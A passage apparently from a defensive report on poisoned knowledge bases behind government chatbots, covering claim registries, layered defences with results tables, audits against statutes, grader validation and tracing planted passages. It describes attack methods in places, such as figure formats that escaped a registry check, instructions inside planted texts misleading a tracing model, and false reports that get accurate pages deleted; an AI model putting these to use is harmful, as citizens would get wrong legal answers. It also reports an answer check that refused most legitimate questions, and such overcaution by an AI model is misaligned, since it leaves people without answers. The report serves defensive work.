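For the test that produced the perfect score, Patil built the registry from the same collection that supplied the passages, and the attacks altered claims that the registry already held. The test therefore shows that the program can spot a difference from a known value, but not how many of a real store's figures a registry would cover. In a separate small test, with no false entries in the registry, the check detected only 83 percent of the alterations.

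Patil also tested for false alarms on text that contains no government figures, so the rate in a working knowledge base is unknown. It could be substantial, because a guidance page may mention last year's amount, the amount for married couples and an example with an invented salary. The program has to avoid flagging any of these as a wrong value for this year's single taxpayers.

Attackers who know about the check can try to write figures in ways that the program doesn't recognise. About 31 percent of 139 such attempts succeeded. That average is misleading because each way of writing a figure either always escaped detection or never did, so an attacker who found one that worked could use it every time. An operator can respond by sending a reviewer any passage that discusses an item in the registry but in which the program finds no figure.

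Finally, most of the sources have to be correct. If false documents outnumber correct ones, the majority's figure is false, and the automatic replacement would remove the correct passage. Copies make this easier to achieve. Three web pages that take a threshold from the same internal table are effectively one source, because a single edit to the table would change all three. An operator can avoid most of this problem by filling the registry from the signed or official text of the law and giving that text precedence over any number of guidance pages. Each entry should name the provision and the dates it was in force, so that the program compares figures for the same provision and period.

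### Three layers on the building guidance

The building-regulation experiment also tested a registry of 145 statements extracted from the official guidance, each with a subject, a value, a unit and a comparison such as "at least". A program checked LightRAG's knowledge graph against the registry and deleted any relation whose number conflicted with a statement.

This graph check had no measurable effect. The statements covered only about half of the 150 questions. The attack that He used in this test also misstated where a rule applied, so it often contained no wrong number to find. And the check deleted relations from the graph but left the planted passages in the results, where the model could still read them.

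Another layer used an NLI model to compare each sentence of the finished answer with the documents it cited. If a sentence was unsupported or contradicted, the chatbot withheld the answer and told the user to consult the original text. The third layer was the provenance filter described earlier.

He ran all eight combinations. The attacker targeted 72 questions and left the other 78 alone. A refusal counts as a wrong answer in the last two columns. The final figure in the table is an estimate from the thesis's pooled results.

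| Layers on | Attack success | Targeted questions refused | Targeted questions answered correctly | Other questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | 0% | 42% | 90% |
| Provenance filter | 2% | 0% | 86% | 92% |
| Graph check | 17% | 0% | 45% | 87% |
| Answer check | 5% | 72% | 5% | 15% |
| Provenance and graph | 2% | 1% | 84% | 91% |
| Provenance and answer | 0% | 77% | 19% | 32% |
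| Graph and answer | 5% | 69% | 7% | 18% |
| All three | 0% | 80% | 17% | about 25% |

He had decided in advance that a defence would pass only if it reduced attack success to 10 percent or to half the undefended rate, whichever was lower. Six of the seven defended combinations passed. But the four with the answer check passed by refusing 69 to 80 percent of the targeted questions, and they lowered accuracy on the other questions by 58 to 74 percentage points. The version with only the answer check answered about one in seven of those other questions correctly.

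The answer check didn't identify the false statements as false either. In this batch of runs, the one registered in advance, it never returned a contradiction verdict. Every refusal followed a neutral verdict, meaning that the NLI model could neither confirm nor refute a sentence.

The check performed poorly partly because LightRAG cites whole files, so it compared each sentence with many unrelated passages and usually found no clear support. It might do much better with a chatbot that cites the exact passage. Even then, a false answer that repeats its source would pass, as it would pass GDS's groundedness test. Without the provenance filter, the NLI model's confidence was higher for wrong answers than for right ones in most comparisons. An answer check needs to use the official text, or passages whose origin the operator has already verified.

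### Attack success, refusals and clean accuracy

A chatbot that refuses every question has an attack success rate of zero, so an operator can't judge whether a defence works from that rate alone. A supplier should always report it with the refusal rate and clean accuracy. In the table above, those two figures are enough to distinguish the provenance filter, which kept the chatbot useful, from the answer check, which made it refuse most questions.

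The operator should also test layers in every combination, because their effects don't add up. On the targeted questions, the provenance filter raised accuracy by 43.5 points when it worked alone and by only 14.8 points when the answer check was also on. The difference between these two effects is the interaction:

14.8 − 43.5 = −28.7 points

The answer check reduced correct answers by 37.5 points when used alone and by 66.2 points when used with the provenance filter. Once the filter had removed the planted passages, most answers were correct, so the answer check had more correct answers to withhold. A supplier who tested each layer separately would have missed this. Testing every combination takes eight runs for three layers and 32 for five, which is practical with a fixed set of questions on a private copy of the system.

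Defences can also create new wrong answers. Dahal and Xiong record four answers to each question, with and without poisoning and with and without the defence. If P is the share of questions on which the defence removes the attacker's answer and J is the share on which it introduces that answer, the net reduction is

N = P − J

In one test, TrustRAG seemed to prevent 20 of the attacker's answers and introduce 20 others, for no net reduction. This count treated any mention of the false claim as a success for the attacker. When the researchers read the 40 pairs of answers, they confirmed 16 of the preventions but only 6 of the introductions, a net reduction of 10. In the other 14 apparent introductions, the chatbot had mentioned the false claim to question or reject it. An operator comparing suppliers' figures needs to know how each one was counted.

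### Checking an interpretation

A claim registry can't detect a false reading that changes no numbers, such as the false readings of the rule on keeping hens. To find one, the operator has to break the rule into parts and compare each part with the law. Suppose a guidance page explains regulation 7 of the invented Heating Grant Regulations, shown below, in four short sentences.

| Part of the rule | Regulation | Guidance page | Result |
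|---|---|---|---|
| Condition | Household income below £22,000 | The same | Match |
| Condition | Application by 31 January | The same | Match |
| Exception | No grant for a household that received one last winter | Not mentioned | Missing |
| Discretion | The department may accept a late application | "We accept late applications." | Stronger than the law |
| Consequence | Anyone who gives false information must repay the grant | The same | Match |

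Both figures on the page are correct, but a household that received the grant last winter would apply unsuccessfully, and someone who relied on the fourth row might miss the deadline and get nothing.

Making the left half of the table is the slow part, and a lawyer should approve it once for each important rule. It has to include definitions from elsewhere in the law, since the meaning of "household" may decide who qualifies. A language model can then extract the same parts from each guidance passage and mark what is missing, added, or stronger or weaker than the law. Words such as "may", "must", "unless" and "only" need particular attention.

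The model should send both texts to a lawyer, and the lawyer, not the model, should classify the difference as a reasonable simplification, a mistake or something that needs investigation. The first run will produce many differences because legitimate guidance also leaves things out. If the team records each decision, later runs need to flag only new differences. An exception that has disappeared from a page is much more suspicious than one the page never included.

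The evidence that a model can do this reliably is indirect. The closest evidence comes from the building-regulation experiment, where the second AI model mentioned earlier rated how well explanatory answers agreed with the official provision. Its ratings mostly matched the strict scoring, and it repeated every verdict when He ran it again. But He's own blind review agreed with the model on only 10 of 14 answers, so the model was consistent but not always right. It also had an easier task than a reviewer of guidance would, because it was given a reference answer as well as the provision.

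According to He, Giri and colleagues found that an NLI-based checker reliably blocked planted instructions but had difficulty with small edits, such as one name swapped for another. Dropping an "unless" is a similarly small edit.

An operator can test how well its model detects altered passages before relying on it. A lawyer takes 50 accurate guidance passages in a private copy of the knowledge base and changes the meaning of 25 without changing any figures. The team then counts how many altered passages and how many accurate ones the model flags. If the model misses a third of the altered passages, lawyers can still use its flags to decide what to read first, but they can't treat an unflagged passage as checked.

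## Auditing the chatbot's answers against the law

An audit of the chatbot's answers can reveal altered passages that checks of the knowledge base missed. The auditor asks questions as a citizen would and compares each answer with one that lawyers have worked out from the law. A fixed collection of these questions and their verified answers is called a reference question set.

Auditors have to take the verified answers from outside the knowledge base. Suppose someone has changed the heating grant's deadline on the guidance page from 31 January to 31 March, and the auditor takes the expected answer from that page. The chatbot would pass if it answered 31 March and fail if it gave the correct date. Asking more questions wouldn't help, because the chatbot's answers and the expected answers would still come from the same altered page.

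Keeping a fixed copy of the expected answers helps a little. If an auditor copied them from the knowledge base in June and someone altered a page in July, the chatbot's new answer would no longer match the copy. But answers would also stop matching after every lawful change, and the audit would still miss anything altered before June.

### The audit procedure

An operator can run the audit in eight steps:

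1. List the rules that the chatbot covers, and note how much harm a wrong answer about each could do.
2. Write questions about each rule from the statute or regulation, using the official site or a signed copy.
3. Have lawyers decide which elements a correct answer must contain.
4. Put each question in several wordings, and in every language the service offers.
5. Ask each version several times, starting a new conversation each time.
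6. Score every answer against the required elements.
7. Investigate each false answer, starting with the passages that the chatbot retrieved.
8. Publish the results, including the number of refusals.

The first step, listing the rules a chatbot must respect, can be a large job. Pitis, Alamdari and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance*, estimated the number of rules for New York's MyCity chatbot. They asked a language model to list the relevant bodies of city, state and federal law. One pass produced 21, but repeated passes produced 141 after the researchers removed duplicates. The model then listed the provisions in a random 30 of these and found about 15 in each, which suggests a total of roughly 2,100, though this is a model's estimate rather than a lawyer's count. The single pass missed five of the subjects on which reporters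 had already caught MyCity giving wrong answers, so an operator who draws up a list in one pass will probably leave similar gaps.

In the third step, lawyers can treat an element as required if someone who didn't know it could lose money, miss a deadline or break the law. For "Can I get the heating grant?", the required elements would be the £22,000 income limit, the 31 January deadline and the exclusion of households that received the grant last winter. A claim registry can supply the figures but not exceptions such as this exclusion. Each reference answer should include its legal provision and the date a lawyer last checked it, so that the team knows which answers to review after an amendment.

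### Existing tests

GDS judges GOV.UK Chat on six criteria: groundedness, relevance and answer rate, factual accuracy, factual completeness, reliability, and reputational safety. It applies them in three ways. Automated tests compare each new version's answers with known answers. Content designers and subject experts, some from other departments, read logs of real conversations. A monitoring program checks the live service and flags possible problems for human review. GDS reports that staff scored 1,084 question-and-answer pairs and 419 whole conversations by hand during the website pilot.

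This programme is thorough at finding a chatbot's own mistakes. However, its factual accuracy criterion compares answers with GOV.UK, which is also the chatbot's source. If someone altered a GOV.UK page, a false answer based on it could meet all six criteria. GDS could close much of this gap by adding a few hundred questions with answers taken from statutes and regulations.

CitizenQuery-UK, a public question set about British government services, has the same limitation. Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026), who describe it in *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, expect its answers to go out of date almost immediately and are developing a way to update them. They collected 2,781 pages from GOV.UK and had a language model write questions and answers from them. They divided the resulting 22,066 pairs into three public sets and one private set. Each question comes from an invented person with an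 age, an income and a home in one of the four UK nations, and its style follows real posts on Reddit and other forums.

They used the set to test 11 general models, which had to answer without searching GOV.UK. A grading model split each answer into separate claims and checked them against the expected answer. If an answer makes C claims, of which S have support, and the expected answer contains K facts, then

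precision = S ÷ C

recall = S ÷ K, up to a maximum of 1

score = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The models' average scores ranged from 0.75 to 0.87 with no example answers in the prompt. Scores varied widely between questions, so some answers were very poor even when the average was good. The models declined to answer at most 1.6 percent of the questions, while GOV.UK Chat leaves 12 percent of the questions within its scope unanswered.

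This score detects poison poorly, even when the expected answers come from the statute. Suppose the expected answer about the heating grant has ten facts, and the chatbot gets nine right but wrongly gives 31 March as the deadline. Precision and recall are both 0.9, so the score is 0.9, which is higher than the average of any model in the test, yet the citizen would still miss the deadline. An audit for altered rules has to fail any answer that contains even one false element.

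The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies disinformation, has run a test much closer to the procedure above, reported in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026). In June 2026 its researchers put 20 questions about voting in each of ten US states to the models behind six chatbots, in English and Spanish, and collected 2,400 answers. Fifteen were ordinary voters' questions, which the researchers discussed with current and former election officials, and five were leading questions based on false or disputed claims. Before scoring the answers to the ordinary questions, the researchers wrote their own full answers from official sites and from reports on new laws and court cases. A language model marked possible errors in the chatbots' answers, seven analysts then scored them, and the team reviewed a sample of 300 a second time.

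In English, 71 percent of the answers to ordinary questions were accurate and complete, 16 percent were incomplete or unclear, and 12 percent were outdated or otherwise wrong. In Spanish, only 55 percent were accurate and complete, mostly because the chatbots more often left out a condition or a deadline. An operator that audits only in English would miss the gap. The chatbots did better with the leading questions, rejecting the false claim in 91 percent of the English answers. But many of those claims were well known and widely debunked, and a false claim about an obscure permit won't be.

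The wording of the question also affected whether answers explained the full rule. Utah asks voters for four digits of an identity number on postal ballots, but in 2026 a ballot without them can still count if the signature matches. When the researchers asked about this rule directly, 10 of 12 answers mentioned the signature alternative. Of 36 answers to broader questions about postal voting, nine mentioned the digits, and only four of those explained the alternative. An auditor should therefore test the same rule with both direct and broader questions.

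A lawyer could also write a wrong reference answer. Arizona's election code gave voters five business days to correct a signature problem, but a later law temporarily changed this to five calendar days. Five of the six models in the test gave the old deadline, and a lawyer who read only the main provision would have made the same mistake.

De la Fuente and colleagues asked each question only once per model and language, so they can't tell which errors were stable and which were due to chance. They also chose states that had recently changed their election rules, so the error rates probably overstate the problem nationwide.

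### The chance of finding an altered rule

An audit of a few hundred random topics will usually miss a small number of altered ones. If a chatbot covers N topics, A of them altered, and an auditor picks n at random, the chance of picking at least one altered topic is approximately

1 − (1 − n/N)^A

With 2,000 topics, 4 of them altered, and a sample of 300, this is 1 − 0.85⁴, or about 48 percent.

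Picking an altered topic isn't enough, because the chatbot may still give the right answer that time. If it gives the false answer with probability q, the chance of seeing at least one false answer is approximately

1 − (1 − q × n/N)^A

In the building-regulation experiment, with five planted passages per question, about a quarter of the answers gave the false value. At that rate (q = 0.25), the chance that an audit finds anything falls to about 14 percent.

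A chatbot may also give false answers even when an audit finds none. If 1 percent of all answers were false, a random sample of 300 would contain no errors about 5 percent of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). An auditor who finds no errors in such a sample can therefore be 95 percent confident only that the true error rate is no higher than about 1 percent. At GOV.UK Chat's early traffic of 15,000 questions in seven weeks, a 1 percent rate would mean 150 false answers. The 95 percent upper limit after n answers with no errors is about 3/n, so lowering it to 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 error-free answers.

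### Improving the odds

The table compares several plans for the same chatbot, again with four altered topics.

| Plan | Questions asked | Chance of seeing a false answer |
|---|---|---|
| 300 random topics, once each | 300 | 14% |
| 300 random topics, three times each | 900 | 21% |
| 900 random topics, once each | 900 | 38% |
| 300 topics, mostly high-harm, once each | 300 | 39% |
| All 2,000 topics, once each | 2,000 | 68% |
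| 150 recently changed topics, once each | 150 | 68% |
| 150 recently changed topics, three times each | 450 | 85% |

In the building-regulation experiment, asking each question three times revealed the false value for 57 of the 150 questions, or 38 percent. The rate would have been 58 percent if each answer were an independent draw, but most of the other questions never produced the false value at all. The table uses the 38 percent figure. With 900 questions to ask, an auditor does better to cover 900 topics once than 300 topics three times. However, adding a topic takes a lawyer's time, while repeating a question takes almost no work, so most operators should do some of both.

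The high-harm plan assumes that three of the four altered topics are among the 400 where a wrong answer would do the most damage. The auditor asks 240 questions about those 400 topics and 60 about the rest. If the alterations are scattered at random, this plan does no worse than the plan in the first row. If an attacker has avoided the high-harm topics, it does badly, at about 4 percent. This is a good reason to keep some random questions.

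Testing recently changed documents is the best use of a small budget, because any recent alteration by an attacker will be among the changes. Comparing snapshots produces a list of these documents. The figures in the table are valid only if all four alterations happened since the last audit and the list is complete, so this plan also needs a random sample.

Some of the questions should be secret. An insider who knew all 300 topics could alter content on other topics, and the audit would have no chance of finding it. A supplier who knew them could correct only those answers. GDS rules out fixes aimed at particular questions for its own chatbot, because every improvement has to work across the whole site, but an inspector can't assume that other suppliers do the same. Some questions should stay fixed, so that results can be compared over time, and the auditor should replace the rest at every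 audit. If the auditor draws a new random set of 300 topics each quarter, the chance of seeing a false answer reaches about 46 percent after a year, provided the alterations are still there.

The auditor can estimate the chatbot's overall error rate only from the random questions. Errors on topics chosen for their potential harm or recent changes are still worth finding.

### Scoring the answers

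Auditors should score every answer as correct, incomplete, false or refused. Here is how these scores would apply to the question "When must I apply for the heating grant, and who can get it?"

| Answer | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Apply by 31 January if your income is below £22,000 and you didn't get the grant last winter. | Correct | Has every required element |
| Apply by 31 January if your income is below £22,000. | Incomplete | Omits the exclusion |
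| Apply by 31 January if your income is below £20,000. | False | Gives last year's limit |
| The deadline was 31 January, but it has moved to 31 March. | False | Calls the current date superseded |
| I can't answer questions about grants. | Refused | Gives no answer |

The fourth row needs its own rule because the answer contains the right date, much as the answers about the fabricated building amendments contained genuine values. The scorer has to consider what a citizen would do after reading the answer.

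The same test helps with answers that are technically complete. The election researchers counted an answer as inaccurate if it presented a conditional outcome as automatic. Under that rule, "Yes, we accept late applications" is inaccurate if the department may accept them but doesn't have to. It also helps to record whether a false answer was once correct, since this may indicate a late update.

A refusal can be the right response. If the law is unsettled or the question is outside the service's scope, the lawyers should say so in the reference answer before anyone asks the chatbot the question. The auditor can then count justified and unjustified refusals separately.

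The scorer also checks whether each cited passage exists in the knowledge base as it stood that day and whether it supports the claim. Passing both checks is not evidence that the answer is right.

For each topic, the report should give the number of answers with each score, not an average. One false answer in nine is reason to check the passages it was based on, even if the other eight are perfect.

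### When a language model can grade

Suppose an auditor takes 300 topics, writes a question about each in three wordings and two languages, and asks each version three times. That gives 5,400 answers. At three minutes each, a lawyer would need 270 hours to score them, so most operators will want a language model to do the first round of scoring.

Studies usually measure how well a model's grades match a person's with Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by luck:

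κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

*Beyond Case Law* (2026) tested a model that grades answers to questions about statutes, using an agency's official answers as the reference. The model and the human raters agreed on 88.3 percent of the answers. Based on the published counts, they would agree on about 55 percent by chance, so kappa is about 0.74, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Two human raters reached a kappa of 0.88 with each other.

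In that study, the model marked 10.8 percent of all answers wrong when the human raters thought them right, and passed only 0.9 percent that the raters thought wrong. For an audit, the direction of these errors matters more than the total. Flagging a correct answer is the less serious error because a lawyer who reads the flagged answers can clear it, while nobody may ever read a false answer that passed.

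Other graders make the opposite mistake and pass faulty answers. Pitis and colleagues trained small models to check real telephone calls about insurance against a list of requirements, and the models passed 19 to 26 percent of the violations. Their main model assigned a confidence of at least 90 percent to most of the answers it wrongly passed, so sending only the uncertain cases to a person would not have caught them. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), a study of a Polish legal examination, the grading model praised the use of legal provisions in answers where the official examiners had found many weaknesses.

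Agreement also tends to be lower on harder legal work. *AppellateGen* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.45 between a model and four legal experts on the outcome of 50 appeal cases. In *BenGER* (2026), which uses problems in German law, the kappa for pass or fail was 0.60. The reviewers' highest and lowest scores for the same answer also differed by an average of 24 points. More worryingly for a chatbot audit, the grader was less reliable on answers written by AI. Its scores for whether the result was correct correlated with the reviewers' scores at 0.76 on human-written answers and 0.62 on AI-written ones.

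Graders agree more when the scoring rules are precise. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), 26 models and three examiners scored 15 answers to the Thai bar examination. All 29 gave similar marks to the ten answers that the official rules settled how to score. The examiners split on the other five, and none of the models reproduced the minority view. A panel of models can therefore look unanimous on a question that lawyers consider open.

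A model can reasonably grade an answer if the lawyers have turned the required elements into yes-or-no questions, such as "Does the answer give 31 January as the current deadline?" The grading model should be given the reference answer but never the passages the chatbot retrieved, since those may be the altered text. It should also come from a different company than the chatbot's model. Majithia and colleagues used one of the models they were testing as the grader, and warn that this model's score may be too high as a result. People should grade the questions on which the lawyers disagree.

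Before relying on a grader, the operator can validate it as follows:

1. Collect 200 answers, 50 of them false. A private copy of the chatbot with altered passages can produce the false ones, and some should call a current rule superseded.
2. Have two lawyers score all 200 separately, then settle their differences.
3. Compare the model's kappa with each lawyer to the lawyers' kappa with each other.
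4. Count separately how many of the 50 false answers the model passed.

The second step matters because a grader's result can depend heavily on the reference chosen. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) describes a grader that matched at least one expert 83 percent of the time but the majority of experts only 51 percent of the time. Across 13 studies, the same review found a median agreement of 83 percent. The third step follows *Judge's Verdict* (2025), which accepts a grader only if its agreement with people falls within the normal range of agreement between people. The human average was 0.80, and the accepted models scored 0.78 to 0.82.

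Even if the model catches all 50 false answers, it could still miss about 6 percent of false answers in general, by the same 3/n rule. Lawyers should therefore read every answer it marks false or incomplete, and a random sample of those it passes. The operator has to repeat the validation whenever the grading model changes.

### How often to audit

Chatbots' answers can change from one day to the next, so an annual audit would capture only one day's answers. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked several leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and scored the answers to 22 of them by hand. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports that most answers were reliable, but some presented old rules as current and others gave one UK nation's rules as if they applied everywhere.

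The following schedule is a starting point, and a service with few users could do less.

| When | What to ask |
|---|---|
| Every day | About 20 high-harm questions |
| Every month | Questions on every topic whose documents have changed |
| Every quarter | A fresh random sample, plus most of the high-harm topics |
| The day before and the day after a new law takes effect | Questions on every provision it changes |
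| Before and after a change of model, instructions or filters | The whole reference set |
| After a burst of edits | Questions on the edited topics |

A court ruling can change a rule as much as a new law can. In 2025, a court ruled that Pennsylvania could not reject a postal ballot only because the voter had misdated the envelope. In June 2026, all six models in the election test still got this wrong in at least one language.

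The operator can define a burst as, for example, twice the usual number of edits to a subject in a week. Many bursts will have an ordinary explanation, such as a new tax year, but the questions are still worth asking then because a planted change is easier to hide among hundreds of real ones.

### What outside auditors need

Operators write their own test questions, choose their own scoring rules and have a reputation to protect, so someone else should audit the service at least once a year. For example, the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which audits the US tax agency, tested an older chatbot that helps people with tax debts. That chatbot gives scripted replies and doesn't use generative AI, so the auditors could follow its set routes from start to finish. TIGTA's *Opportunities Exist to Improve the Quality of Chat Applications* (2026) reports that 29 of 206 routes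 needed better responses and that 44 of 53 typed keywords got no useful reply. A chatbot that writes its own answers has no such list of routes, so auditors have to test a sample of its answers.

The agency's records were a bigger obstacle. Its reports for the live chat service, where staff take over from the chatbot, showed one employee handling 603 conversations at once, although the system allowed three. The reporting system also kept only 18 months of data, and the agency had no measures of how well either service performed. A log that omitted the retrieved passages, the model version or the time would similarly hinder an auditor looking for altered content. The contract with the supplier should require the log to include those fields and let the auditor check a sample of entries against real conversations.

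Auditors also need to ask questions without warning, as TIGTA does at the IRS's walk-in offices. Its staff made 91 surprise visits and asked employees one of three standard questions about tax law, although guards turned them away nine times, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *TIGTA Made 91 Surprise Visits to IRS Taxpayer Assistance Centers*. TIGTA's *Limited Testing Showed That Taxpayer Assistance Centers Did Not Always Provide Accurate* (2026) found that the guidance was not always right. Testing a chatbot this way is far cheaper, but the auditor should use ordinary accounts so that the operator can't recognise the questions and treat them differently.

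How an auditor reaches the chatbot can also affect its answers. De la Fuente and colleagues reached five of their six models through developer interfaces, and acknowledge that the public versions may have different instructions and filters. In States United's *AI and Elections*, researchers asked Google's AI the same kind of voting questions in a private browsing session and from an account with a history of visiting sites sceptical of elections. An auditor of a government app should ask most questions through the app itself.

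Finally, the auditor needs dated snapshots of the chatbot that can still run. The Straits Times reported that America.gov's answers about the 2020 election changed within days of its launch. Outsiders could only guess at the cause. With snapshots from before and after the change, an auditor could ask each copy the same question 50 times. If one copy gave the false answer 20 times and the other never did, chance would be a very poor explanation for the difference.

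## Tracing, removing and correcting a manipulated answer

Suppose a caseworker takes two calls in one morning from people who got the wrong deadline for the heating grant from the department's chatbot. Both think they have until 31 March to apply, but the real deadline is 31 January. In this version of the example, nobody compared the snapshots in December, so the false date has been on the guidance page for 41 days.

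Correcting the page at once seems the obvious response. But the indexing program would then overwrite the altered text, and the team could lose the evidence of what the chatbot had been retrieving. A safer order is:

1. Save the reported answer, the passages behind it, a snapshot of the knowledge base and the model version.
2. Switch the topic to a fixed answer or a human adviser, and put a correction on any public page that repeats the claim.
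3. Find the passage responsible.
4. Compare it with the law, and decide whether the cause was a mistake, a late update or manipulation.
5. Remove the false text and restore the correct text.
6. Rebuild everything derived from the false text.
7. Test the chatbot again before reopening the topic.
8. Tell the people who got the wrong answer, then the public.

The first two steps don't depend on knowing the cause, so a prepared team can finish them within an hour. The saved copies belong in storage that publishing accounts can't edit, because the attacker may be using one of those accounts. A lawyer should write the fixed answer from the regulation. Helpline staff need the same text, or they may look up the rule on the altered page.

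### Replaying the question

To find the passage responsible, an investigator sends the saved prompt to the model again with one passage missing. If the false answer disappears, that passage probably caused it. The investigator should cut the passage from the saved prompt and leave the store alone. Deleting it from the store would make the search fetch a replacement, and the answer might change for that reason instead. Answers vary, so each version needs several runs. Here are invented results for the heating grant, with five passages in the prompt:

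| Passages left in the prompt | Answers giving 31 March |
|---|---|
| All five | 9 of 10 |
| All but the guidance page | 8 of 10 |
| All but a summary called "Winter help at a glance" | 9 of 10 |
| All but one of the other three | 8 to 10 of 10 |
| All but the guidance page and the summary | 0 of 10 |

When an investigator removes the five passages one at a time, none appears to cause the false date in the answer, because two of them contain it and either is enough to produce it. The investigator finds the cause only by removing both together.

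Cui and Liu (2026), in *Needle-in-RAG*, automate this search and extend it to the text within a passage. Their program hides up to five passages in turn, then up to five sentences in the most influential passage, then up to 12 shorter phrases. It trims the best phrase to the shortest piece whose removal still suppresses the false answer. If the false answer persists, the program keeps that text hidden and searches again, for up to three rounds. Cui and Liu scored the overlap between the text the program picked out and the text the attacker had planted, with 1 as a perfect match. Depending on the attack, the average score was 0.86 to 0.98 on Natural Questions and 0.69 to 0.96 on a set of Bing search questions. This precision lets an agency replace one sentence and keep the rest of a page that people need.

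The program searches for text that supports the false answer, so it is poorly suited to finding a dropped exception. Hiding a page that omits the exception won't restore it to the answer. An investigator can instead add the official provision to the saved prompt and see whether the answer improves.

### Searching beyond the saved passages

Other planted texts may have narrowly missed the cut for this answer and could replace the removed passage tomorrow. RAGForensics, a method from Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, searches for them too. It starts from the question and the wrong answer that a user reported, and works as follows:

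1. Retrieve the k passages closest to the question.
2. Ask a language model whether each passage pushes the reader towards the reported answer, whether or not that answer is true.
3. Set aside the passages that do, and retrieve again.
4. Stop after finding k passages that don't.

With five planted texts and k = 5, this takes about ten model calls. In tests with three attacks and three public question sets, the method classified 97.4 to 99.6 percent of the texts correctly and missed at most 3.2 percent of the planted ones.

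RAGForensics did much worse against attacks that make a chatbot refuse to answer. In *Who Taught the Lie?*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) found that it missed 54 to 87 percent of those texts on two question sets, because instructions inside the texts misled the judging model. Their newer method, RAGOrigin, scores each candidate text by its similarity to the question, how well it predicts the question's wording and how well it predicts the wrong answer. In the main tests it missed at most 1 percent of planted texts and wrongly flagged at most 3 percent of genuine ones. A trace took about two seconds on a machine with eight graphics processors and cost at most $0.0004 in model fees. RAGForensics costs about the same, so an agency's main expense will be staff time.

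Neither method can establish that a passage is false. RAGForensics would flag an official page with a typing error as readily as a forged one. RAGOrigin always divides its candidates into two groups and labels one of them poisoned, even if all the candidates are genuine. An attacker could exploit this by reporting correct answers as wrong, so that the agency deletes accurate documents. The researchers acknowledge this risk and recommend a human check. For a legal chatbot, a person would compare each flagged passage with the statute or regulation before removing it.

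There is little research on this stage. Xu and colleagues found few defences for the knowledge base itself, and these two traceback papers are half of them.

### What the logs must hold

An operator has to start keeping the necessary records before anything goes wrong. Cui and Liu's program saves the question, the ranked search results, the exact passages in the prompt, the full prompt and the answer. A gap in the records limits the investigation in a particular way:

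| Missing record | What the team can no longer establish |
|---|---|
| Passages sent to the model | Whether a stored text or the model itself supplied the false date |
| Full prompt or model version | Whether a replay matches the original conditions |
| Snapshot | What else the search could have found that day |
| Answer and a way to reach the person | Who needs a correction |

Privacy is a reason to keep fewer records, because people's questions about benefits can reveal their income, illnesses or immigration status. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), which covers a different kind of AI system, argues that some operators can't lawfully or safely keep complete records. Its suggestions include redacting particular fields, shortening retention and storing sensitive material separately under its own controls.

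A chatbot operator could delete the questions and answers after a short period but keep the date, the identifiers and hashes of the retrieved passages, and an encrypted contact reference for signed-in users. The agency couldn't replay an exchange from this smaller record, but it could count the answers that drew on a false passage and contact some of the people who received them. The record is still personal data, because a passage about disability benefit reveals something about the person who asked.

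### Removing what the false text left behind

Deleting the file may leave its contents in several other places.

| Where the false text can remain | Repair |
|---|---|
| Other chunks of the document, with their embeddings | Delete every chunk that has the document's identifier |
| Descriptions in a knowledge graph | Rewrite them from the remaining sources, or rebuild the graph |
| Stored answers and other caches | Clear every entry on the topic |
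| Summaries and translations | Make them again from the corrected page |
| Claim registry and reference answers | Check them against the law, in case someone copied the false date |
| Other websites and chatbots | Send a correction to known users of the content and ask them to reindex it |

Deleting the embeddings is the easy part of removing a manipulated answer. In *Ghost Echoes*, Mukkuzhi, Uwayisenga and colleagues (2026) deleted records by identifier in 270 trials across five systems for storing embeddings, and no deleted record appeared in the search results afterwards. They also argue that deleted records still influence searches, because the results shifted after the deletion. This is weak evidence, since removing the top result changes the list anyway.

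Knowledge graphs are harder to clean because their merged descriptions can keep text from a blocked document, as happened in the building-regulation experiment. *Lightfoot* (Allu, 2026) reviewed 17 open-source systems that use such graphs and found that only five could delete a document. None of the five had documented or tested whether the result matched a graph that had never contained the document. LightRAG needed 2,187 model calls and 3.7 hours to remove a tenth of a collection of 11,402 passages, or about two calls and 12 seconds per passage. Deleting a single page should therefore take little time and computation, but the deletion may be incomplete.

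An operator can check the removal with Allu's audit, which builds a fresh index from the surviving documents and compares it with the cleaned index. Allu's system passed this audit on two collections. By default, the system also deletes log entries that cite the removed passages. This suits a request to erase personal data, but after a poisoning attack it would destroy evidence, so the operator has to export those entries before removing the passages.

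Removing content that came from a manipulated source is faster with a record of which items come from which sources. The method in *Agentic Unlearning* (2026) uses such a record to delete items that rest only on the removed source and keep those with other support. If the removed source contained false text, keeping an item isn't always safe. A summary of four accurate pages and one page with an altered date may still give that date, so someone has to rewrite it.

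The team should also search for the claim itself in documents with no recorded link to the deleted one, since it may survive there. *MemCut* (2026) tested the memory of AI assistants by deleting the conversation in which a user had disclosed a fact, and could still recover 85 to 99 percent of the facts from other records.

Removing false text doesn't guarantee a correct answer. After RAGForensics removed the planted texts, the attacker's answer appeared in at most 12 percent of cases, but the chatbot answered correctly in only 40 to 84 percent. When Zhang and colleagues also added a correct passage for each question, it answered correctly in 96 to 100 percent. They marked these passages and instructed the model to trust marked text as the newest information. A public service shouldn't copy the marker, because an attacker who learned it could use it too. Restoring the official sentence through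 the normal admission check is safer.

### Judging intent and coordination

The investigator first has to rule out an error by the model itself. RAGOrigin does this by asking the model the question without any documents and attributing the error to the model if it gives the same wrong answer. This identified 97 percent of the errors that no attacker had caused. The test is less reliable for law. If the deadline was 31 March in an earlier year, the model may remember that date from training, and the investigator would then miss an outdated or altered page that gives the same date.

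If the page is at fault, comparing its edit history with the history of the law usually shows whether the problem is a late update or an unexplained change. Several signs suggest that a change was deliberate or coordinated, but each can have an innocent explanation.

| Sign | Innocent explanation to rule out |
|---|---|
| Several documents make the same false claim | They all copied it from one page |
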